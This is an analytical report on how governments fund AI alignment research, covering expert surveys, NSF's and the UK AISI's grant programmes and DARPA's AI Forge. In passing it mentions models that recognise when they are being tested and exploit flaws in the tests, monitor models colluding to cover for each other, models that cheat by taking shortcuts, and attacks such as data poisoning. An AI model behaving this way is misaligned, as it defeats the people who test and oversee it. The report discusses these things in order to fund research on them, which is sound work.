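Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers in December 2024 and analysed 1,580 replies. The median respondent put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power at 10%, up from 5% in the previous survey a year earlier. The survey probably under-represents staff at the leading companies, who now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts found its names. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to reply.

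A higher estimate of the danger strengthens the case for action, but that action could be regulation or slower development instead of research. The 70% figure is more relevant to funding, but it does not show who should pay, how much, or which other research should lose money.

### Disagreement among experts

Experts who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about which danger to address first. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts each named their top three concerns from a list of 24. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%, followed by concentration of power at 23.5% and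 disinformation at 22.1%. None of the top five concerns was specifically about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

The Cybernews poll supports the same conclusion. Playtech reports that most respondents saw the main risks in how people use AI and in its effects on society, and that nearly half expected its long-term effect to be good. A small online poll is weak evidence about the whole profession, but researchers with these views could support more money for safety and want little of it to go to alignment without contradicting themselves.

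Alignment researchers disagree too. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, they disagreed most about building AI whose safety people can verify mathematically. It averaged a middling 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability, but the 12 raters differed so much that some must have thought it very promising and others nearly hopeless. A funder that followed the averages would pass it over, but Britain's ARIA has backed research of this kind. Even the top-ranked topic, forecasting new AI abilities, had a critic, who worried that it would also help developers create them.

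Consensus documents tend to obscure such disputes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) went through several rounds of comments from conference participants to set out points of broad agreement. That process helps identify research that few experts would oppose, but is less useful for finding an unpopular idea that deserves a small grant.

Governments should also avoid treating these documents as independent opinions, because they share contributors and sources. Seven of the 14 members of the Singapore steering committee, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, also signed the call for one-third of research budgets. The Singapore document draws on the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. Other panels are very small. For example, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks research areas by importance and cost-effectiveness on the advice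 of just over 20 experts, 14 of whom attended its workshop.

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* is more cautious about policy than its chair, Bengio, has been elsewhere. It describes serious gaps in the evidence. For example, reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit flaws in the tests. This supports the survey respondents' enthusiasm for better tests. However, the report makes no specific policy recommendations, so a minister can cite it to show that a problem is unsolved but not to justify a particular budget.

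### Interests and missing questions

Many of the experts could benefit from the funding they recommend. O'Brien and colleagues found respondents mainly by inviting researchers whose papers they had used as examples of each topic, so many respondents were probably judging whether their own line of work deserved another $10 million. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check how much this affected the results.

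Self-interest does not fully explain experts' recommendations. The people who rated deep learning theory had chosen it as an area of expertise, but gave it some of the lowest marks in the survey. The signatories of the one-third proposal include a chief technology officer and several company founders, as well as academics who might win grants. Experts also know things that disinterested outsiders do not, such as which experiments have already failed.

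A more basic difficulty is that different people rated different topics. Seven specialists in multi-agent systems rated their own subject highly, while ten people who had chosen scalable oversight rated debate lower. Multi-agent research may be more promising, or its specialists may be more generous raters. A funder could find out by asking one panel to divide a fixed budget among all the topics, with no member allowed to fund their own.

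The surveys also barely cover the choice of funding instrument. O'Brien and colleagues asked about an "additional targeted investment", so respondents who agreed were endorsing reserved money. They were not asked whether the same $10 million would do as much in a general AI programme, or whether it should pay for university grants, doctoral students or a contract with milestones. The report suggests many policies, including scholarships, tax incentives and cheaper access to models, but respondents did not rate them.

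In written comments, five of the 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities said the main obstacle was a lack of money to pay top researchers. Another respondent wanted support for independent researchers and university laboratories to work with the most advanced models, which would require cooperation from the companies that develop them as well as a grant.

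## Grant calls reserved for AI safety and alignment

The experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues had to imagine what a reserved fund would achieve, but NSF and Britain's AISI have each run one. AISI's call drew a large response, including from researchers in other fields, but both calls closed to new applicants within a year of opening. It is too early to judge the results of either.

### NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

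NSF planned to spend $20 million on the programme, half in the 2023 fiscal year and half in 2024. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. Applicants could ask for up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four years if they planned to test their methods on a working system.

A "learning-enabled system" is anything with a machine-learning component, from a chatbot to the controller of a power grid. Each applicant had to define safety for a particular system in plain English, list the conditions under which it would be safe, propose a way to measure its safety, and plan a rigorous trial. Someone working on a delivery robot, for example, might promise that it would never come within a metre of a pedestrian, provided nobody ran towards it. NSF returned without review any proposal missing a required part.

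NSF also tried to prevent researchers from relabelling other work as safety research. It refused proposals that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better accuracy on standard tasks, and proposals that applied existing machine-learning methods without studying their safety. It also excluded research on defending systems against attackers, although AISI later allowed such work if it bore on AI safety.

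Alignment researchers were eligible, since NSF's list of unsafe behaviours included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is a fair description of goal misgeneralisation. However, the first round of grants went mostly to engineering projects. Researchers at the University of Virginia, for example, set out to find rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, and then to fix the software. The Harvard project was closer to alignment, since its researchers sought mathematical assurance that generative AI would not stray from its intended behaviour.

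The demand for a precise definition of safety may explain much of this. An engineer can specify how far a car must stay from a pedestrian, but nobody has a comparable formula for whether a chatbot is being honest with its user, and finding one is a large part of the alignment problem. The rule kept out vague proposals, but it may also have favoured control engineers. Another possible explanation is that few alignment researchers applied, and only NSF's files could show which is right.

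The first-round projects cost just under $1 million each on average. The programme took no more proposals after a second deadline in January 2024, and NSF has since archived it. Some of the research continues. GrantEngine, a website that copies grant records, lists a partnership project that tests safety methods on small self-driving cars and runs until July 2027.

### How the Alignment Project chose its grantees

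AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government later joined its backers. AISI invited universities, companies and independent teams from any country, whereas NSF had accepted only American universities and non-profits.

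The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted people from outside the field, so it arranged its research agenda by discipline. An economist or a cryptographer could go straight to the questions that suited their training. Some parts of the agenda were much more detailed than others, and AISI's launch post, *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, acknowledges that many of the alignment questions concern scalable oversight and debate. AISI explained that the extra detail mostly reflected what its staff and collaborators had worked on, not the importance of those areas. The experts in O'Brien's survey ranked scalable oversight middling to low, so a funder that had followed them would have written a different agenda. However, AISI accepted proposals on questions it had not listed.

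Applicants had six weeks to submit an expression of interest, a short outline with a rough budget. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* sets out five criteria that every proposal had to meet: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether the research would produce something people can use), and the team's ability to deliver. Each shortlisted team then had about four weeks to improve its proposal with help from an AISI "Research Sponsor". A separate panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions.

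The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

| Stage | Proposals | Success rate at this stage | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | Over 800 | | |
| Shortlist | 101 | Under 13% | AISI's Research Sponsors |
| Grant | 60 | 59% | Separate panel and selection board |

At most 7.5% of applicants to the Alignment Project won a grant. About seven in eight proposals failed at the first stage, when sponsors reviewed the expressions of interest. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AI Security Institute (AISI), 2025) explains that sponsors stay off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias", because they would be judging proposals they had helped to write. AISI's staff are well qualified to review expressions of interest, but an approach they thought hopeless would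 have had little chance of reaching the panel, and alignment researchers disagree a good deal about which approaches are hopeless.

The fund's growth is better evidence of how many applicants had good ideas than a low success rate, which mainly shows that many people wanted the money. New backers had raised the fund from £15 million to £27 million by the time AISI announced the grants in February 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the company's contribution as paying for more projects that had already passed vetting. If £27 million paid for 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000, and £15 million would have paid for about 33. With only the original £15 million, AISI would probably have run out of money before it ran out of proposals it considered good enough.

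It is harder to say how much of this research was new. AISI asked applicants to justify their need for its money, but it also let people rejected by its earlier grant schemes reuse their applications. Some of the 800 proposals may therefore have been existing plans. Funding such plans is a good use of a grant if nobody else would have paid for them, but counting them overstates how many people the call drew into alignment.

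### What the grants provide

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and covered all eligible costs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered the programme up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, which matter to academics who want to experiment on large models. AISI's researchers advise the teams, typically in a monthly call. Companies could receive venture capital instead of a grant, in exchange for equity.

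Some of the terms are more like those of a managed programme than an ordinary research grant. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after a team has reported on its milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A small non-profit may struggle to cover a researcher's salary until the money arrives, though a university can do so easily.

The timetable was also short. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. It expected teams to start about two weeks after signing the agreement. Applicants pointed out that this left no time to hire anyone, and AISI replied that the applicants could build recruitment into their plans. AISI would pay for a doctoral student's work on the project but not for a full doctorate, and it excluded training costs because it expected teams to already have the necessary skills.

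These terms suit researchers who already have a team they can turn to a new problem. They are less suitable for training new alignment researchers or for a theorist who needs three years to find out whether an idea works.

### What some of the projects test

The most ambitious project among AISI's published examples is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded. LawZero wants to build a system that is safe by design. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone. The system also tracks the sources of its information, so that it can treat a claim on a web forum as an opinion instead of a fact. Delaney and colleagues found only two company papers on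 safety by design, so this grant plausibly fills a gap that companies had left.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. With their colleagues, they will apply the same mathematics to AI systems. In one part of the project, they will study when making AI systems forget makes them easier to control. Unlike an employee, an AI system can be built to forget a conversation. In principle, a model that checks another model's work could forget each case afterwards, which would make it harder for the two to develop a habit of covering for each other.

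At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying how training selects one of the many models that fit the same data. Standard training methods work well, but researchers can't easily predict which model these methods will produce. Silverstein and a colleague had already developed an alternative whose results follow a known probability distribution. The grant will fund work to test it at a larger scale and find out whether it can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions.

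The Stanford project may also have a capability spillover, because the team will test whether a change to the design of language models speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, developers will have a good reason to adopt the method even if it does nothing for alignment. The project might also count as relabelling, since the method existed before the call. But the experiments on steering address a new question about the method, and an alignment fund can reasonably pay for them.

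Four Canadian projects joined through CIFAR, a research organisation that committed C$1 million. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that each will receive C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta will study failures that are too rare for ordinary testing to find. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions once in every million conversations. A company that tests it on 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of seeing no failure, but if 100 million people each use it once a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. Statisticians in other fields have tools for estimating such small probabilities. Jiang will adapt them to language models, so that regulators and developers could compare two models that both pass every ordinary test.

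Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, will test whether a modest amount of corrective training after a model's release can reliably remove bad behaviour. Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where both are fellows, gives the example of a model that learns to cheat at its task by taking shortcuts. A negative result would also be useful, because it would show that developers need a more fundamental safeguard. The third Canadian project, led by Zhijing Jin in Toronto, applies game theory to groups of AI agents, one of the subjects that companies have neglected.

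General funders could have supported several of these projects. A statistics panel, for instance, might well have liked Jiang's proposal. Bergemann and Morris seem less likely to have written theirs without a call for economists' help, although only they could say.

### Who paid the £27 million

British officials have described the £27 million in different ways. In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called it "available". In March *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026), described a consortium "distributing up to £27m". By August the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* was reporting that over £27 million "were awarded to over 60 projects" in the first round.

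These statements are compatible if the £27 million was a limit in the spring and AISI had committed all of it by August. An average grant of £450,000 fits the published range, so the later claim is plausible. But AISI pays in arrears, so much of the money can't have reached researchers by August. Some of it may never be cash, because the announcements don't make clear whether the total includes computing credits or venture capital. The £27 million is best read as the value of the support the coalition has promised.

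The British government has not said how much of this came from taxpayers. When an applicant asked who was ultimately funding the project, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) answered that it was a coalition led by AISI, which the department funds, but gave no sums.

The published contributions put an upper limit on British taxpayers' share of the £27 million fund. OpenAI gave £5.6 million and CIFAR gave C$1 million (roughly £0.5 million), which leaves about £21 million from everyone else. If the £27 million includes all of AWS's computing credits, the remainder falls to about £16 million. Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, the Australian government and several smaller backers must have provided some of that, so British taxpayers paid for less than four-fifths of the fund, and possibly less than half.

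Whether the fund seems large depends on the comparison. DIGIT, a Scottish technology publication, called £27 million "a rounding error" beside the trillions going into AI development. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the original £15 million, or about $20 million, with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment projects in 2024. By that standard the British fund was a large addition, at least until the same philanthropy, under its new name, gave $160 million to Resolution in 2026. Transformer's comparison is more useful for judging what a grant adds, because most of the money going into AI development would probably never have reached academics such as an economist at Yale.

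### Company money and independence

OpenAI contributed almost half of the £12 million that AISI added to the fund. The company sells the kind of system the grantees study, so it has an interest in which questions they ask and what they publish. OpenAI says its money does not "create a new program or selection process, nor influence the existing process".

The timing supports this. AISI published its agenda in July 2025, closed applications in September and aimed to decide on them in November. OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026, so the grant could hardly have affected what people proposed and probably had little effect on which proposals reached the final stage.

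However, the programme's rules give every funder some influence. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants that each funder might review and score proposals by its own criteria, and that the other funders might set their own terms. CIFAR's money went to researchers in Canada, so at least one funder used the shared process to find projects that suited its own purposes. OpenAI could likewise have chosen among vetted projects without changing the selection process, and its statement would still be true, though there is no evidence that it did so.

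Restrictions on publication are a more serious concern. AISI said that any restrictions would depend on the type of project and who was funding it, and it advised applicants to check with the funder before releasing results. If a team on AISI's standard terms found a simple way to make a leading chatbot deceive its users, it would deal only with the government. If a company had funded the work, the team might first have to find out whether the company could delay the paper. It would be reasonable to delay the paper for a few weeks while the fault was fixed, but not to let the company block it.

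Some of the programme's seven expert advisers have ties to its funders or grantees. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, and Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, won a grant for Scientist AI. AISI says that the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, and that it considered conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. Nothing suggests that Bengio had a say in LawZero's grant.

NSF set a stricter rule for its co-funders, barring employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. Outsiders can check this rule much more easily than a promise to manage conflicts of interest. But extending it to every adviser's organisation would exclude some of the researchers best qualified to receive funding, because alignment is a small field and they often work with the best-qualified advisers.

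On this evidence, OpenAI's money posed little threat to the first round's independence. The risk would grow if AISI came to rely on it. At the average grant size, £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects, and officials who feared losing that many might avoid topics that annoyed the company, even if nobody asked them to. AISI could reduce the risk by putting company money into a common pool that no company can earmark, guaranteeing every grantee the right to publish, and listing who paid for each project.

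### The second round

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the 60 grants in February 2026, it promised a second round that summer. But by August it had written on the project's website that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason there. If the first round had used up all £27 million, AISI would have needed new money for a second, and the extra £120 million the Treasury announced for it in October came too late for the summer.

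The second round therefore offered researchers nothing. This was probably worst for applicants who had narrowly missed out in the first round. AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for a later round, although it gave no individual feedback to the 700 or so who missed the shortlist.

Holding so few rounds also weakens one of the main arguments for reserved funding, that a dedicated call draws researchers into alignment. An economist who spends a year learning the subject needs to expect funding for the second and third years. NSF's call had two deadlines and AISI's had one. General grant programmes usually accept proposals every year, so a researcher who fails in one round can plan for the next. A government could make a reserved programme equally stable by committing to annual calls, but neither of these governments did.

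### AISI's smaller schemes

AISI ran two other grant schemes, both with smaller awards and neither mainly about alignment. The first was the Systemic Safety Grants. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* describes a plan to award about 20 exploratory grants with UK Research and Innovation, with larger bids to follow. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announces the 20 winners, who received up to £200,000 each to study how AI might disrupt hospitals, financial markets or transport, and how to protect them.

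The second was the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* puts its budget at £5 million. The fund covers research on topics including cyberattacks, the misuse of AI and the safeguards that attackers try to bypass.

| Scheme | Main subject | Total money | Size of grant | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Provable safety of systems that use machine learning | $20m planned | Up to $1.5m | 11 in the first round |
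| Systemic Safety Grants | Protecting society and infrastructure | At most £4m for the 20 grants | Up to £200,000 | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | Security and misuse | £5m | £50,000 to £200,000 | At least 25 if it spends the full sum |
| Alignment Project | Alignment and control | £27m | £50,000 to £1m | 60 |

The Challenge Fund made additionality a condition. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* asks for "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is the right criterion, but applicants have every reason to claim they meet it, and reviewers have little means of checking. Such a condition may therefore favour applicants who give the bleakest account of their other funding prospects.

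### Results so far

It is too early to say whether the Alignment Project has worked. AISI announced the grants in February 2026 and recommended projects of six to 24 months, so many will still be running in 2027 and some may finish in 2028. Each team must then submit a report on its findings and their impact, which AISI will check against the agreed outcomes. Those reports should show whether the teams did what they promised, but not whether the research would have happened without the grants.

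NSF set itself a more ambitious test. It would consider Safe Learning-Enabled Systems a success if developers could explain, with rigorous evidence, why their systems were safe in unpredictable surroundings. Some of the programme's projects run until 2027, so it is also too early for a final verdict on it. The test will also be hard to apply. If self-driving cars become provably safer, NSF's $20 million will have been a tiny part of global spending on them, and nobody will be able to say how much it contributed.

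AISI has a better opportunity because it knows which 41 proposals reached the final stage and failed. It could follow the funded and unfunded teams for several years and count how many of the unfunded ones found money elsewhere and did the research anyway. If most of them did, the grants added less than they seem to have. If most went back to their earlier subjects, that would be good evidence for reserved funding. The comparison would cost little, since AISI already has the names, but it would be rough because the groups are small and the panel presumably chose the better proposals.

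## Programmes managed toward a technical goal: DARPA, AI Forge and ARIA

NSF and AISI chose their projects and then largely left the teams to carry them out. In a managed programme, the funder keeps making choices after the work begins. Two such programmes are relevant to alignment: AI Forge, which DARPA launched in 2026 with NSF and CAISI, and Safeguarded AI, run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Both cover subjects that companies had largely neglected. But a manager can only steer toward a goal that somebody knows how to measure, and AI Forge gives each team one year, which is too short for many basic questions in alignment.

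### How a managed programme runs

The manager has to decide at the start how to measure progress toward the goal, and usually signs up several teams with competing approaches. The agreements with these teams can take different forms. DARPA's *HR001126S0010 Amendment 01*, the solicitation for a current programme on decentralised AI, lists options including procurement contracts, cooperative agreements and "other transactions", which are exempt from many of the ordinary purchasing rules.

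The work then proceeds in stages, with a review at the end of each. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is spending €125 million on new kinds of AI this way. Ten teams get up to €3 million each in the first of three stages, and at most six will continue after a progress review. SPRIND risks no more than €30 million before it sees any results, and keeps about three-quarters of the money for the teams that pass. The programme aims for more capable AI rather than safer AI, but a safety programme could use the same stages.

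Suppose a manager wants a tool that can tell a model's deceptive answers from its honest ones 95% of the time. After a year, independent testers try each team's tool on models the team has never seen. One team scores 70% and another scores 52%, barely better than chance. The manager ends the second team's contract and gives its funding to the first.

This only works if the test is good. The testers need models they know to be deceptive, which in practice means models trained to deceive. A tool that catches those might still miss deception that arises by accident in ordinary training, and the manager would have dropped the wrong team.

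### Two earlier DARPA programmes

DARPA has long funded AI research. Its *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* puts spending on the agency's AI Next campaign at more than $2 billion since 2018, and describes a later initiative, AI Forward, that concentrates on trustworthiness. Two DARPA programmes from these years covered subjects close to AI Forge's.

The first, Explainable AI, ran from 2017 to 2021. DARPA wanted machine-learning systems that could explain their decisions to users without becoming less accurate. Eleven teams worked on two kinds of task: sorting through images and other data, and following what an autonomous system was doing. Psychologists studied what makes an explanation useful. By the time the programme's managers published a retrospective in 2021, more than 12,000 people had taken part in the teams' experiments. Users preferred systems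 that explained their decisions, but the explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, and complicated ones could make performance worse.

The programme produced a public toolkit of explanation methods, but its teams mostly studied systems far smaller than today's chatbots, and language models soon surpassed those systems. Four years after the programme ended, the White House said that developers still often could not explain why a language model produced a particular output.

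The second programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, announced in 2019, dealt with people deceiving AI systems, as when an attacker puts a sticker on an object so that a camera system misreads it. It did not address deception by AI systems. Earlier defences had tended to stop one attack and fail against the next, so DARPA asked for defences that would work against whole classes of attack. Teams tested them on a shared platform called Armory. In 2024 DARPA passed the programme's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is now one of AI Forge's sponsors.

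Neither programme made AI explainable or robust in general. Their most durable products were experiments that showed when explanations help and a platform on which anyone can test a defence. DARPA still funds work on measurement. TRAILS, a university institute for trustworthy AI, reports that researchers in Maryland and New York have a $1.8 million DARPA award to develop benchmarks for the robustness of language models. The experts in O'Brien's survey most wanted better tests, so it is useful that managed programmes are good at producing them.

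### From the AI Action Plan to AI Forge

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which called for a technology programme led by DARPA, in collaboration with CAISI and NSF, "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* notes that the plan is not an executive order, so it recommends actions without directing anyone to take them. The plan treats AI as a race the United States must win, chiefly against China. Its stated reason for the research is that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence or anywhere else that lives are at stake.

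In January 2026, DARPA, NSF and CAISI held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other government officials. According to DARPA's subsequent report, *AI Forge*, the participants agreed on the research challenges. DARPA does not list universities among the participants, although universities are to do all the research.

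The report came out on 1 June 2026. It divides the subject into three "thrusts" with five challenges each.

The interpretability thrust aims to let people understand and predict what AI systems do. Most current methods show which features of the input mattered to a decision, but DARPA wants to know which mechanisms inside the model caused it. Another challenge is explaining failures that build up slowly. For example, an AI agent that orders spare parts might misread a message in March and exhaust a depot's budget by June. An investigator would have to trace the failure back to that message, possibly without being able to look inside the model.

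The AI control thrust seeks ways to keep AI systems doing what their operators intend, including future systems more capable than today's.

The adversarial robustness thrust covers deliberate attacks, including poisoned training data, attackers who learn from each failed attempt, and attackers who teach harmful behaviour to systems that keep learning after release. One challenge concerns groups of AI agents in which an attacker has taken over some of the members. Multi-agent interactions were among the neglected subjects that O'Brien had suggested DARPA take on.

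DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months, and the second list is already quite different. *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, on the programme website run by the company GovSignals, lists nine challenges instead of fifteen and adds a fourth thrust, AI assurance. Evaluating AI systems that do science has moved from the interpretability thrust to the new one. None of the nine titles mentions multi-agent systems, though a broader heading may still cover them.

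Frequent revision keeps the programme up to date, which would have helped the Explainable AI programme when language models arrived, but it also makes planning difficult. A rejected team may submit a revised idea in a later cycle only if it fits that cycle's challenges, so an academic could spend six months improving a proposal and find that the challenge it was written for has been dropped.

### Pitch Day and the terms of an award

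AI Forge gives less power to one manager than DARPA's older programmes did. It has a programme manager, Matthew Marge, but GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes a selection process in which a Governing Council makes the decisions. Riverside Research, a non-profit, handles the administration:

1. Riverside sends the call for proposals to universities that have joined the AI Forge forum.
2. Each university that wants to compete submits a five-page abstract with supporting documents.
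3. The Council picks some of the teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day.
4. The Council chooses the winners, and Riverside negotiates subcontracts with their universities.
5. The teams work for 12 months and then demonstrate their results to the Council.

DARPA has used pitch days before. At its December 2024 event on AI and biotechnology, 77 applicants presented and 42 won awards. Of the 42 winners, 29 had never worked for the agency. A pitch day can therefore bring in new people, which is one of the main aims of a reserved programme, although some of them may already have been working on the subject.

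DARPA expected to make several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more, according to *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information it issued with the challenge report. The first cycle capped each project at $1.5 million, including labour and overheads but excluding cloud computing and access to models. Five awards at that cap would cost $7.5 million, plus computing and model access.

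A university may submit only one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. If it submits several, Riverside will evaluate only the first that meets the rules. A large computer science department with ten suitable groups therefore gets the same single entry as a small department with one group, and administrators at the large university have to choose between the groups. They may well prefer a famous professor to a young one with a stranger idea. Researchers can partly get around the limit by joining other universities' proposals as co-leaders, which they may do any number of times.

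Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers working in the US can take part, even as technical leads, but they need approval before the pitch stage. Permanent residents must complete the same forms as other foreign researchers. These rules are normal for a defence programme, but they are a serious drawback in a field that recruits worldwide. The Alignment Project, by contrast, accepted applications from anyone in any country.

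The licensing rules are much more open. DARPA wants teams to release their results under permissive open-source licences, and told universities not to respond if they could not accept shared intellectual property. The work must also qualify as fundamental research, which the US government generally allows to be published freely. The sponsors are largely military, but because the work is not classified, other alignment researchers should be able to build on the results, and rival governments can read them.

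The nearly 130 responses to DARPA's request for information are weaker evidence of urgent national demand than DARPA claims, because a response took at most eight pages, committed the university to nothing and put it on a list of possible recipients. The Alignment Project's 800 outlines, each with a budget, are better evidence of how many researchers had a project in mind.

AI Forge has a research agenda and interest from many universities. Its first cycle has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. The programme's website listed 129 participating institutions, but no active projects or published results by which to judge it. GovSignals later promised a schedule for the next cycle on 23 October.

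### What companies get out of it

The companies at the January workshop helped decide what the universities should study. DARPA tells companies that AI Forge will let them draw on the country's best university researchers, gain credibility in national security and "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future systems. It also warned universities that company experts might read their responses to the request for information.

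In return, academics get large models and the computing power to run them. This matters because lack of access to models is one reason some safety topics have few papers. In *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA's launch announcement, Marge argues that the research needs both massive scale and deep, mission-driven work, and that neither universities nor companies can easily supply both on their own.

Companies may use public money for research they would otherwise have paid for themselves. DARPA argues that companies neglect the challenges because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This is only partly convincing, because the three companies that Delaney and colleagues studied had already published on interpretability and robustness, though not on control in the narrower sense of limiting the damage a badly aligned model can do. Judging by what companies had published by mid-2024, money for control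 is therefore more likely to produce research that would not otherwise have happened. In the other two thrusts, interpretability and robustness, the Council would have to look for problems specific to the armed forces, such as connecting a model to very old military software.

### Whether a military sponsor funds alignment

The problems DARPA has stated for AI Forge go beyond making weapons and intelligence systems more reliable, contrary to the simplest objection to the programme. DARPA's report discusses goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation, the two sources of wrong goals that the *International AI Safety Report* describes. DARPA also wants to prepare for human control of systems more capable than any that now exist, which is more than a buyer of current systems needs.

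DARPA lists some alignment research under unexpected headings. The first list's challenge on scientific discovery concerns how to check the work of an AI system that knows more than its human judges, and DARPA names scalable oversight as part of the answer. Counting only the control thrust would miss this research. The whole robustness thrust, however, concerns outside attackers, so about a third of the first list is security research rather than alignment in the strict sense.

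The programme has support among people who care about alignment. *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shares Marge's announcement and calls the project a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military systems. That hope is reasonable, because armed forces will use AI whether or not anyone has solved alignment, and a misaligned military system could do great harm.

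Still, the sponsor's purposes affect what the programme is likely to neglect. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, and all but NSF and CAISI are defence or intelligence organisations. When DARPA writes of human intent, it generally means the operator's intent. A drone that does what its commander wants is aligned in this sense, even if the commander's aim is criminal. AI Forge offers little to researchers who study whose intentions an AI system should follow, or how it should act when people's values conflict.

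DARPA also wants AI to be used more widely, and the programme's working hypothesis is that the research can speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies. NSF assistant director Erwin Gianchandani predicts in the agency's announcement that AI Forge "will propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security. One of the challenges is to fix the security problems of systems that keep learning in the field, on the assumption that their benefits outweigh the risks. If researchers succeed, the armed forces will deploy a kind of system that might otherwise have been too dangerous to use. That could be a good outcome, but it is a form of capability spillover that the sponsor intends.

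A sponsor with this aim has less reason to pay for research that might show a system should not be used at all. DARPA still has some reason to do so, because it wants evidence that officials can rely on when they decide whether to certify a system, and a sound test will sometimes show that they should refuse. AI Forge funds real alignment research, but only the part that an armed force needs, so a government that relied on it alone would leave much of the rest unfunded.

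### Whether one year is long enough

DARPA describes the AI Forge projects as both fast-paced and fundamental, an unusual combination. The Pentagon's main programme for university teams, the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), gives them five years. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards* reports that the services received 451 outlines for the 2026 awards, asked for 74 full proposals and chose 20 teams, whose funding will continue only if the research makes progress and Congress keeps providing the money.

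| Scheme | Length of project | Money per project | Money per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge, first cycle | 12 months | Up to $1.5m, plus computing | Up to $1.5m |
| MURI, 2026 | Five years | $7.5m on average | $1.5m |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Up to three or four years | Just under $1m on average | About $0.25m to $0.33m |
| Alignment Project | Six to 24 months recommended | £0.45m on average | About £0.2m to £0.9m |

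An AI Forge project with the maximum funding gets as much money per year as a MURI project, but lasts a fifth as long. One MURI team wants a mathematical foundation for AI that combines learning from data with logical reasoning, which it hopes will make the AI's conclusions more reliable. Ventsias (2026), in *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*, reports that the University of Maryland's part of that project is worth up to $1.4 million over five years. AI Forge could give one university slightly more than that for 12 months of work.

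Few academic groups can double in size for a year and then shrink again. A professor has to find staff, get them access to the models, do the research and prepare a demonstration within the 12 months. DARPA seems aware of the problem, since it asked universities whether they could sign a subcontract within 30 days. The timetable favours groups that already have the people and a half-finished idea. A project is also much shorter than a doctorate, so a student who joins one will need other funding to finish the degree.

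Short projects have advantages in this field. A study of how a model behaves can be out of date within a year because developers have replaced the model. A bad project also wastes less money if it ends after 12 months. A year may be about right for building a test or comparing existing methods on a new model.

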